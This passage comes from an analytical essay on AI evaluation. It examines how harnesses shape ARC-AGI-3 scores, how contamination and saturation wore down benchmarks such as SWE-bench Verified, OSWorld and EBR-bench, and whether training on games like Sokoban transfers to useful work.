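| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the standard harness, raising reasoning effort from medium to maximum added 24 points. It also nearly halved the cost, because the model solved games in fewer actions and so needed fewer requests. With the adapter, effort made almost no difference. The conclusions of a study of reasoning effort would therefore depend on which harness it used.

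*OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so a continuous record of play may matter more than the preserved reasoning.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9% score, and news reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made the same comparison, pointed out that Astra had used the adapter and Sol the standard harness. When both used the standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol. Switching Astra to the adapter at maximum effort added another 36 points.

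Those two numbers don't measure the model's share and the harness's share. To see how much the gain from a better model depends on the harness, an evaluator would also need GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the semi-private games with the adapter. OpenAI's result of 38.3% on the easier public games suggests that the adapter wouldn't have brought Sol close to Astra's score. The harness made a large difference, but that difference depended on a strong model.

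### December 2026: the order changes

By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* table listed scores close to 100% for several models. The table gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness. The foundation released its 2026 results on 4 December, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported scores with the standard harness for three of those models.

| Model | Standard harness | Score in ARC Prize's table |
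|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |

The scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon in the last column come from provider adapters. Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads by two points in the table. Gemini 4 Argon is far behind in the first column but almost level with Claude in the second.

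The standard harness makes a model decide what to write down for later. Claude may be better at keeping notes, which is a useful skill but not the same as working out the rules of a game. When the adapters remove much of this advantage in note-keeping, most of the difference between the scores disappears too.

The same table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, which is its standard-harness score, and GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches its adapter score. A reader comparing the two would attribute the whole increase to progress in the models.

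Tufa Labs won the separate prize competition with 72.56% on the fully private games, according to Faisal. Winning entries must be open source, and they run without an internet connection, so teams couldn't use a commercial model or its adapter. The score reflects what a team could build around models it could run itself, so it doesn't belong in the same ranking as GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%.

### Pokémon with different tools

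Long public playthroughs of Pokémon raise the same difficulty and are less well documented. OpenAI cites a streamed run in which GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed with a harness that supplied only images. Orak let agents play Pokémon Red from text, while VideoGameBench allowed no such help with Pokémon Crystal. Finishing a game from images alone is more impressive than finishing it with a written map. The games and goals also differ, so saying that a model can play Pokémon means little without describing its harness.

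### A fixed harness or the best one?

Supporters of a fixed, minimal harness want to compare models. If every model gets the same prompt and memory, a higher score can't come from a better-engineered harness. Keeping the harness minimal also guards against disguised answers, such as a list of strategies that someone worked out by playing the games.

The same harness can still suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning from one turn to the next, so a harness that deletes it tests them under conditions that are rare in normal use. The deletion might hurt another company's model less. The foundation's first setup was minimal, but its rules about what to keep and what to delete still changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score a great deal.

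Others want to know what a complete system can do, and they should test it with the best available harness. A company that plans to use an agent will run it with memory and tools. So will anyone trying to misuse it, which is a reason for safety testers not to rely on a bare model. But how good the best available harness is depends on how long people have spent looking for one. A low score may only mean that nobody has found the right harness yet, and a high score may not carry over to another game, as the Duke experiment showed.

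The argument for a minimal harness is strongest against software written for one benchmark and much weaker against general features, such as preserved reasoning, that work in any long task. *ARC-AGI-3* itself expects good general ideas to move from outside harnesses into the models' own services. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of o1. The foundation can't see what tools a commercial model may use behind its interface. A "model score" already includes some software that an evaluator would call a harness if it ran outside the interface.

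Publishing both scores, with the settings and the cost, is better than choosing one. The gap between them shows how much a model depends on help with its memory. Both scores are hard to interpret without the name of the set of games.

### Harnesses in domain benchmarks

Scores on domain benchmarks can also depend on the harness, for example on whether a SWE-bench harness lets the model run the code or a WebArena harness lists the buttons on a page.

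Published comparisons often change both the model and the harness. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra with an updated version of Codex, its software for agents, completed tasks on the web benchmark Mind2Web 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the existing version. This figure doesn't show how much of the speed came from Codex, and it measures time, not success. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to run GPT-5.6 Sol in the updated Codex and GPT-6 Astra in the existing version.

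Domain benchmarks have one advantage over games, which is that they can test a model in a harness people buy and use, such as Codex. The score then measures the combination they will work with. A module that reads a Sokoban board out of the game's data has no use outside Sokoban, so the points it adds don't help a customer judge the agent they would get.

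## How long does each kind of benchmark stay useful?

Benchmarks become less useful through contamination and saturation. A benchmark is contaminated when its content or solutions were in a model's training data, so a high score may come from memory. It is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Either can happen without the other. A model trained on every fix in a coding benchmark may still fail most of the tasks, and every model may get full marks on a newly written arithmetic test. New questions of the same difficulty can replace contaminated ones, but a saturated benchmark needs harder questions.

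Several games have stopped being useful tests at least as quickly as the domain benchmarks, even though two features of games should, in theory, help them last. A program can generate a new Sokoban level in moments, and a two-player game gets harder whenever the opponent improves.

### Checking for memory in Super Mario Bros. and Ace Attorney

Pictures and scripts from famous games are all over the internet, so *lmgame-Bench* tests two of its six games for contamination.

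To test whether models had memorised the first level of Super Mario Bros., the team shuffled frames from it and asked models to put them in order. Only a few models did moderately well, and those that ordered the frames better didn't play significantly better. The team concluded that the models relied on what they could see rather than on a remembered sequence.

That is plausible, but the test is weak. A model can order some frames by matching the scenery at their edges, which takes no memory of the game. Scores in Super Mario Bros. also vary so much between runs that a link between memory and success would be hard to detect. Finally, the test doesn't measure general knowledge that could help a model play but doesn't help it order frames, such as the fact that a block marked "?" may contain a mushroom.

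For Ace Attorney, the team checked whether models reproduced transcripts that fans had put online. They used Sentence-BERT, a program for comparing the meanings of passages, to measure how close the models' output was to the transcripts. Models whose output was closer scored higher in the game, and the correlation was strong, especially in a subset of six models.

The team then hid the names, reworded the text and required models to reason before answering. The correlation disappeared, and the models' ranking now matched a separate judgement of how well they reasoned.

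A strong model may both remember more text and reason better, so the original correlation doesn't prove that memory raised the scores. The correlation's disappearance is better evidence that it did, because a model that reasons well should still do so when the names change. But the team changed three things at once, so it is unclear which one mattered. Even with new names and wording, a model may recognise a case from its clues and remember who did it.

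### What a large number of positions protects

*lmgame-Bench* doesn't test the other four games for contamination, arguing that they have so many possible positions that any overlap with training data is negligible. A 2048 board has 16 cells, each of which is empty or holds one of 11 tiles from 2 to 2048. That allows up to 12¹⁶ boards, or about 180 quadrillion, though play can't reach all of them. A ten-by-ten Sokoban level has 64 cells inside its outer wall. If each can be wall or floor, there are 2⁶⁴ layouts, or about 18 quintillion, even without boxes. Most would be unsolvable or dull, but a tiny fraction of them would still far exceed the number of levels that people have published.

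The large number of possible levels protects a Sokoban test only if someone generates new ones for it. If the evaluator reuses published levels, their solutions may be online. This is less of a problem for 2048 because random new tiles soon take most games to an unfamiliar position.

A model may also have read advice that applies to every level of a game, however many levels there are. Players may learn from a Sokoban guide not to push a box into a corner unless the corner is a target, or from a 2048 guide to keep the largest tile in a corner. A model that has read such guides has an advantage over one that must work these rules out. This is a serious problem for an evaluator testing whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar game, but not for one measuring how well it plays Sokoban, since people read guides too.

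### The end of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task set it had helped produce, had lost its value. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark gives two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

Both problems arise because the benchmark takes its tasks and tests from GitHub. The fixes were public before the benchmark existed, so they may be in the training data of a model trained on GitHub.

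The two faults also make each other worse. If a test requires a detail that the bug report never mentions, a model that hasn't seen the original fix will probably fail, while one that has memorized the fix can pass. Higher scores near the top of the scale may therefore reflect more memorization.

By June 2026 the top scores were close to the maximum. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that Claude Fable 5 led a public leaderboard with 95.0%, followed by Claude Mythos Preview with 93.9%. The two models were about five tasks apart, and the leader had only 25 left to solve. Because so few tasks remained and some tests were faulty, the ranking is a poor guide to which model repairs code better.

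### OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld lost its usefulness mainly through saturation. In 2024, Xie and colleagues found that the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks, compared with 72.36% for people. By 2026, leading agents were near the benchmark's ceiling, though the remaining faulty tasks make it hard to say exactly where that ceiling is. Scores from before and after the 2025 repair also aren't directly comparable.

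The team released OSWorld 2.0 on 26 June 2026. It has only 108 tasks, but Epoch AI reports that a skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours per task, compared with about two minutes in the original. The tasks come from several professional fields and use desktop and web applications in a real operating system. An agent gets 500 steps by default, up from 15 in the first OSWorld experiments.

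A single mark at the end would say little about where an agent went wrong in a task of that length. Each task therefore has an average of about 27 weighted checkpoints, and the leaderboard reports two results:

- **Partial score:** the average fraction of checkpoints that the agent satisfies.
- **Binary accuracy:** the share of tasks in which it satisfies every checkpoint.

Suppose every task had 27 equally weighted checkpoints and an agent always missed one. Its partial score would be 96% and its binary accuracy would be zero. If the agent instead passed each checkpoint independently with probability *p*, it would complete a task with probability *p*²⁷, so it would need a *p* of about 97.5% to complete half the tasks. Real checkpoints aren't independent, because one early mistake can cause several later failures. Failures therefore tend to cluster in the same tasks, and binary accuracy should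 be higher than *p*²⁷.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported an OSWorld 2.0 score of 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The times come from simulations. The scores probably include partial credit, because Epoch AI describes binary accuracy as low even for frontier models. If so, models can still improve on the benchmark mostly by completing whole tasks without a mistake.

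Longer tasks have kept the benchmark useful for longer, but they require many checkpoints. At 27 each, the 108 tasks need about 2,900, and any of these could contain the kinds of fault that took months to repair in the original.

### Private, newly generated and newer games

Keeping a test private, as AI GameStore does with 90 of its 100 games, can guard against contamination but doesn't prevent saturation. During 2026, scores on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games rose from below 1% to almost 100% with some harnesses. ARC Prize has noticed that once a frontier model has inferred a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Scores on a game that depends on a few discoveries can therefore rise from near zero to near the maximum in one model release.

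Another remedy is to generate new material. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* has 100 computer-generated chess positions that appear in no other source. The model must choose the single best move, as judged by the chess engine Stockfish. A model cannot have memorised these positions, but its training data may include a lot of writing about chess. Benchmarks such as gg-bench also generate new rules, though a new game may closely resemble an old one.

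A sequel offers a rough check on how much a model depends on familiar material. In Slay the Spire, a strategy game, the player builds a deck of cards and fights a series of enemies. The game is nearly a decade old, so models know a lot about it. Epoch AI's benchmark SpireClimb also includes Slay the Spire 2, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give these win rates:

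| Player | Original, base difficulty | Original, hardest | Sequel, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 17% | 35% |
| Top human players (estimates) | not given | 85% | about 95% |

The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so Astra's higher win rate doesn't mean it plays the newer game better. But Astra also did better relative to top players, winning a fifth as often as they did in the original and more than a third as often in the sequel. If its results had come mainly from memorised advice about the first game, it should have fallen further behind them in the second. Some of that advice probably applies to both games, so the comparison can't rule out help from memory.

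SpireClimb also benefits from adjustable difficulty. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that frontier models could barely beat the game months earlier but now win more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting, so that setting no longer separates them well. At the hardest setting, the best result is 20%, by GPT-6.1 Sol. The game already included this harder setting, whereas XLANG Lab had to write new tasks.

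### EBR-bench: learning a little-known game

Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers for EBR-bench, its test of learning through repeated play, because models were unlikely to know the game well. The game consists almost entirely of cards and needs very little spatial reasoning, so poor vision shouldn't limit a model's performance. It requires both long-term strategy and turn-by-turn tactics.

Each player builds a 24-card deck before setting out. Harmful events cause fatigue, which removes cards from the top of the deck, and the in-game day ends when the deck runs out. The deck therefore serves as the player's health, time and supplies. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round, which allows about 15 rounds a day. Random play takes 3.5 fatigue per round, which allows 5.3 rounds. At launch, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, which allows about 7.7 rounds.

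In the current version, Epoch AI gives an agent eight playthroughs for practice and then two that count. The score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that the agent meets in the better of those two. Objectives include completing missions and unlocking rewards. The agent has the rules, a card lookup tool and a map, but must discover the objectives itself. For most models, software summarises the agent's record whenever it reaches 250,000 tokens, so agents have to keep notes to be sure of remembering specific facts.

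A high score could come from a strong start instead of learning. Epoch AI therefore also runs each model with only two playthroughs, both of which count, and tells it to score as high as possible immediately. The difference is the learning score:

learning score = best of the last two playthroughs after practice − best of two playthroughs without practice

If a model completed 13 objectives after practice and 9 without it, its learning score would be 4. Both figures are the best of two attempts, so neither condition has an extra chance of a lucky result.

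People can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch AI compares their last two playthroughs with their first two. This may exaggerate how much people learn, because they knew their early attempts didn't count. But Epoch AI reviewed the records and found no one who had treated those attempts as throwaways.

In the July 2026 tests, models hardly improved even when they played 30 times, and they tried few decks. The main choices allow 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 broad types of deck, and the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest. Each model used its most-used type in at least half of its practice attempts, and one used nothing else. An experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

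By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one experimental setting, while other frontier models had gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* later named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Difficulty learning from practice had seemed general in July, but it had largely disappeared in the best models by early December.

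EBR-bench itself nearly saturated even sooner, when it was less than three months old. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts with the card that Epoch AI then banned. The best human player had used the same card, but Epoch AI wanted to measure how well models learn the whole game rather than whether they find "one weird trick". The ban left room for scores to rise, but it also made the game less like the commercial version.

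How much of the learning score reflects learning is also debatable. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch AI, concluded that it "may measure continual learning" but that its setup held models back. Agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested forcing agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it regards keeping good notes as part of the ability it wants to measure.

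The harness affects scores here too. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the harness summarised the model's record at 250,000 tokens than when the summary came much later. The difference is nearly three objectives, about as much as several frontier models gained from eight practice games.

The game also won't necessarily stay unfamiliar to models. Epoch AI thinks focused training could plausibly improve their results, and that AI companies probably just haven't made it a priority. A widely reported benchmark gives companies a reason to train models on the game.

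### Matches between models

Evaluators can also have models play each other. Google and Kaggle, its site for data-science competitions, do this on Game Arena, where language models compete at games such as chess. A model's rank depends on the results of its matches, so there is no answer key to memorise, and its opponents get stronger as models improve.

A common way to turn match results into ratings is the Elo system, which chess organisations use for people. If players A and B have ratings *R*ᴀ and *R*ʙ, A's expected score against B is

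*E* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*ʙ − *R*ᴀ)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. With equal ratings, *E* is 0.5. A 200-point lead gives A an expected score of about 0.76, and a 400-point lead about 0.91.

Ratings can change after every match, rising when a player does better than the formula predicts and falling when it does worse. They can also be calculated all at once, by finding the set that best fits all the results. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) does this for 62 programs that play StarCraft: Brood War. Language models write some of the programs instead of playing the game themselves, but the calculation is the same. Every pair of programs plays six games, for a total of 11,346.

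The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change none of the predictions, so the scale has no natural zero and no maximum. If a new model has an expected score of 0.76 against the current leader, its rating will be 200 points higher, however strong the leader is.

The game itself can still limit how well ratings separate players. In tic-tac-toe, two competent players always draw, so their ratings would bunch together. Ratings can also change when different models enter, because the method uses one number for each player's strength. One number per player can't describe the results if A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

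A model can also win matches without playing well. Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* had models play StarCraft: Brood War against each other. GPT-6 Astra, at extra-high reasoning effort, won all 18 of its matches, yet Swerdlow judged that no model played above beginner level. Some of the older models stopped to think as if the game were turn-based, and their opponents destroyed them in the meantime. A perfect record also doesn't give a definite Elo rating, because a higher rating always makes 18 straight wins a little more likely.

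Fixed opponents of known strength help solve this problem. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) tests model-written programs against programs that people wrote for StarCraft competitions. GPT-6 Astra's programs scored highest among the models but won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest human-written ones, a gap of about 450 Elo points. Unlike a rating among models alone, this result shows how far models are from a known standard. But a fixed standard also brings back the ceiling, because once models beat those three programs every time, the benchmark can't measure further improvement until someone finds stronger ones.

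### Have games lasted longer?

So far, these benchmarks haven't stayed useful for long. OSWorld's successor came out after just over two years. The easiest setting of Slay the Spire went from difficult to nearly solved in about six months, and EBR-bench needed a rule change in under three months.

This comparison is unfair to games, though, because OSWorld began in 2024, when agents could do very little, while the games arrived when models were already much stronger. A fairer comparison is between OSWorld 2.0 and EBR-bench, which came out within a week of each other in mid-2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.6% on one and was getting perfect scores on more than half its attempts at the other. Two benchmarks are too few to settle the question, but they give no reason to think that games saturate more slowly.

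Games take less work to renew than desktop benchmarks. Evaluators can raise the difficulty, ban a card, generate new levels or bring in a stronger opponent, whereas renewing a desktop benchmark usually means writing new tasks and checkers. However, every renewal makes old and new scores harder to compare. After the card ban, Epoch AI relied on tests of several models to argue that the scores it hadn't replaced were still comparable.

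## Does skill at games predict or improve useful work?

Game scores can forecast how well models do useful work if the models that play well also work well, and games can serve as training if practice at them makes a model better at work. Evidence for one of these claims isn't automatically evidence for the other. *lmgame-Bench* offers some evidence on both. It reports correlations between game scores and results on other tests, though mostly exam-style ones, and it also trained a model on games and measured what else changed.

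### Training on Sokoban and Tetris

The team started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It used reinforcement learning to train one version on the six-by-six Sokoban puzzles and another on a form of Tetris with a four-by-four board and pieces two cells long. It then tested both versions and the original on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks; GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems; and BIRD, a test of writing database queries. It also tested them on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a written request.

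| Test | Original model | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, six-by-six | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Tetris, two types of piece | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Blocksworld, text version | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, 1D version | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, 2D version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| GSM8K, one attempt | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
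| BIRD | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

The most interesting result for useful work is on WebShop, where practising Sokoban nearly tripled the model's score even though Sokoban has no products, prices or search box. *lmgame-Bench* concludes that skills from grid games "can benefit real-world decision-making".

Another possible explanation for the gain is practice with the prompt format. The team used the same format for these tests as for the training, so the trained versions had practised replying in it over many turns and the original hadn't. A model that scores 7 on WebShop may be failing partly because it writes actions the shop can't carry out. Counting invalid actions before and after training would show how much of the gain came from this. So would training another copy on an exercise that uses the same format but requires no planning.

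The Blocksworld results also make me doubt that the model became a better planner in general. If it had, it should also have improved on the text version, but it hardly did. The gains came in the two versions where the original model did badly, so the model may have learned to read a layout.

The paper reports that neither game's training transferred to GSM8K or BIRD. That is a fair summary for GSM8K, but the BIRD score fell by 7.5 points after Sokoban training, almost a third of the original score. The model may have lost some skill at writing queries, or the drop could be chance. If each figure were a success rate over 100 tasks, chance would typically shift the BIRD difference by about 6 points and the WebShop difference by about 5, so only the WebShop change would stand out. With 1,000 tasks, both changes would stand out. Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs.

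### Learning from stronger models' games

Park and colleagues trained two small Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, to imitate stronger models playing games. They collected records of models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini playing the 12 games in Orak, and kept the highest-scoring ones. Each record includes the stronger model's reflection on its last move, its plan and its next action. This gave about 11,000 examples, and GPT-4o reworded each one ten times.

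The table shows the models' results before and after training. The game results are for situations that weren't in the training records, such as new characters or stages.

| Test | 1B, before | 1B, after | 3B, before | 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street Fighter III | 0.0 | 42.0 | 12.0 | 40.0 |
| Darkest Dungeon | 0.0 | 93.4 | 87.2 | 92.0 |
| Slay the Spire | 0.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| StarCraft II | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
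| Baba Is You | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| WebShop, easy | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
| WebShop, hard | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.6 |

The larger model improved on WebShop and, according to Park and colleagues, on the mathematics test Math500. The smaller model showed no benefit outside games, and its WebShop scores fell to nearly zero. Park and colleagues suggest that a model may need to be a certain size before practice at games helps it elsewhere.

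Some of these results again suggest that format affected the scores. Before training, the larger model scored exactly zero on both versions of WebShop, below the smaller one, and after training it did better on the hard version than on the easy one. Neither result is what you'd expect from a gradual improvement in shopping skill. Park and colleagues say the gains within games came largely from producing valid actions more reliably.

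The training also combined two possible causes of improvement, the games and the imitation of GPT-4o. A small model that copies thousands of a stronger model's reflections and plans might improve at mathematics whatever those plans were about. Training the same Llama model on GPT-4o's records of an unrelated activity, such as planning journeys, could help separate the two effects. The quality of the play clearly mattered, since the 3B model's Darkest Dungeon score fell from 87.2 to 40.0 when the team trained it on low-scoring records instead.

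### Why transfer doesn't make a game score valid

Even if the gains on WebShop are real, they would not show that a model's Sokoban score predicts how well it uses websites.

Transfer is the effect of practice on one model, whereas a forecast depends on differences between existing models, which can have many other causes. Typing lessons may help students finish their exam essays, but typing speed is a poor way to rank writers. Conversely, people with large vocabularies tend to understand what they read, but memorising a list of rare words probably won't improve anyone's reading much.

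The three versions of Qwen show that a game score can predict performance on one kind of work and mislead about another. The Sokoban-trained version has the highest Sokoban score, followed by the Tetris-trained version and then the original. Their WebShop scores follow the same order, but their BIRD scores reverse it. The choice of game matters too, since the Tetris-trained version scores far higher than the other two on one-piece Tetris but six points lower than the Sokoban-trained version on WebShop. Three versions of one model are too few to establish a general rule.

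The two Llama models give a clearer reason for caution. After training, they were about equally good at all five games in the table, but on WebShop the larger one scored 8.4 and 12.6 and the smaller one 0.5 and 0.0. Before training, their scores had differed in Street Fighter III and Darkest Dungeon. Training on the games removed the difference in game scores but not the difference in ability. A game may therefore stop being a good predictor once AI companies start to train on it, even if the training improves other skills.

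### How well do coding tests predict one another?

Before asking a game to predict coding ability, it helps to know how well coding tests manage it. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives scores for seven models on four of them. Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin, and two of the seven models, SWE-2 and SWE-1.7, are its own. It also built FrontierCode. Here are the ranks:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
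|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| SWE-2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| SWE-1.7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Rank correlations between pairs of these four tests run from 0.54 to 0.82. SWE-1.7 ranks last on every test, which raises these correlations, and without it the lowest correlation falls to 0.26. Claude Fable 5.1 ranks second on three tests and sixth on the other. SWE-2 has the highest score on one version of Terminal-Bench (92.8%) but less than half of GPT-6 Astra's score on a later version (27.3% against 57.9%).

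Some of these gaps are too small for the order to mean much. On DeepSWE, for example, Kimi K3, Grok 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 are within 1.1 points of one another. Even so, coding benchmarks don't all measure the same skill. A game whose scores correlated at 0.6 with one of these benchmarks would predict it about as well as some other coding benchmarks do, so it would be unreasonable to require a correlation of 0.95.

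Broader averages can also mislead about particular kinds of work. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also calculates versions for particular subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164. Astra's 170 for mathematics is a record, but it trails Fable in software engineering, by 164 to 167. On that evidence, the overall leader would be the wrong choice for writing software.

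### Two models, two games, two kinds of work

Evaluators have tested Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in the same month, on both games and work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do. Astra met an average of 65% of the graders' criteria, and Fable scored 17 percentage points higher, although the two models score about the same on Epoch AI's index.

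The other model ranks higher on GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm prepared its 206 tasks with 14 specialised suppliers. They cover 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology, but leave out fields such as government and real estate, where the firm expects the strongest models to matter less. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering.

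The abstract games of ARC-AGI-3 don't settle whether skill at games predicts useful work. With the standard harness, Fable leads Astra by 11 points, which agrees with Epoch AI's result. In ARC Prize's main table, where Astra's score comes from its maker's own memory system, Astra leads by two points, which agrees with GDPx. An advocate of games can therefore claim a correct prediction either way by choosing the harness or the kind of work afterwards. Matching the order of two models is also weak evidence, because a random guess would be right half the time.

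Comparisons of absolute scores are more striking than comparisons of rankings, but not much more informative. Mantell and Stewart reported in one newsletter that the best models win over 90% of Slay the Spire runs at the base difficulty and that no model could yet take over any of 11 tasks at Epoch AI. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that the model beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels. The same model averaged 65% on Epoch AI's tasks.

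These gaps show that a model can master a game without being able to master a job. Game scores could still be useful for predicting job performance, because the prediction only has to rank the models correctly. Similarly, a school test that every good student passes can still identify those who will struggle at university.

### Four readings of GPT-5.6's low score

GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how hard it is to interpret a disagreement between game scores and other benchmarks. The model was strong at mathematics, and it trailed GPT-6 Astra by only four points on Epoch AI's overall index and by 72.7% to 74.1% on DeepSWE. Yet it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games in the standard harness.

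The low score on the games may have been a useful warning of a weakness that the other tests missed. Mathematics and coding benchmarks use material that resembles the training data, so a model may do well on them and still have trouble with a situation nobody has explained to it.

The harness could also explain the low score, since new memory settings nearly tripled the model's score on the public games. Even with those settings, the model scored below OpenAI's estimate for an average human tester, so the harness explains a good part of the gap but not all of it.

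A third possible explanation is the scoring rule, which squares the ratio of human actions to the model's and so penalizes wasted moves heavily. OSWorld 2.0, which tests desktop tasks, has no such rule. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only about seven points below GPT-6 Astra on it, although Sol took roughly 75 minutes per task and Astra took 40. If OSWorld 2.0 also multiplied scores by the squared ratio of times, with Astra as the baseline, Sol's 65.7% would fall to about 65.7 × (40 ÷ 75)², or 19%. This is only an illustration, since minutes aren't actions, but the game scores may reflect wasted moves more than failure.

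The fourth possibility is that the games and the desktop work draw on different abilities, and neither score is wrong. Anyone who had used the 7.8% to forecast desktop performance would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to do very badly, but it was only about seven points behind.

We can at least partly test these readings against one another. Rerunning the model with other memory settings tests the second, and recalculating the scores without the square tests the third. To test the first, an evaluator would need work that is unfamiliar in the same way as the games, such as tasks in an office program invented for the test, and would check whether the models that fail at the games also fail at this work.

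### When the test is a piece of work

The best argument for domain benchmarks is that they require less extrapolation to useful work. An agent that repairs a real bug or fills in a real spreadsheet has already done something that somebody might pay for. With a game, the evaluator has to infer some underlying ability from the agent's play, then infer job performance from that ability, and either inference can be wrong.

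The argument depends on the checker passing only work that people could use, and on the tasks resembling the rest of the job. SWE-bench is weak on the first point because it accepts any code that passes the tests, however badly written.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark meant to close that gap by judging whether a project's maintainer would merge each solution. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and marking criteria for their own code. The criteria cover correctness, the quality of the agent's tests, style, and whether the agent changed things it should have left alone. A solution scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion whose failure would make a maintainer refuse the change. Other solutions get a weighted mark.

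The maintainers spent over 40 hours on each FrontierCode task, about eight times what OSWorld needed. The original 150 tasks therefore took more than 6,000 hours, which would have cost between $600,000 and $1.2 million at $100 to $200 an hour. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's rate of wrong passes is 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench. If SWE-Bench Pro wrongly passed 20 bad solutions in every 100, FrontierCode would pass about four.

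### What FrontierCode 2.0 adds

The second version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), requires bigger changes. The model solutions touch 67% more files than in version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, the request may mention a bug in one place when the same bug exists in neighbouring code, and a thorough agent should fix both.

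Cognition contrasts this with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent must write a faster version of a program for comparing networks. The instructions list what to include, what to leave out and how the checker will measure speed, including the size of the test cases. The programming is demanding, but the agent doesn't have to infer what the user wants, so in that respect the task is closer to a game than to an ordinary request from a colleague.

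| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

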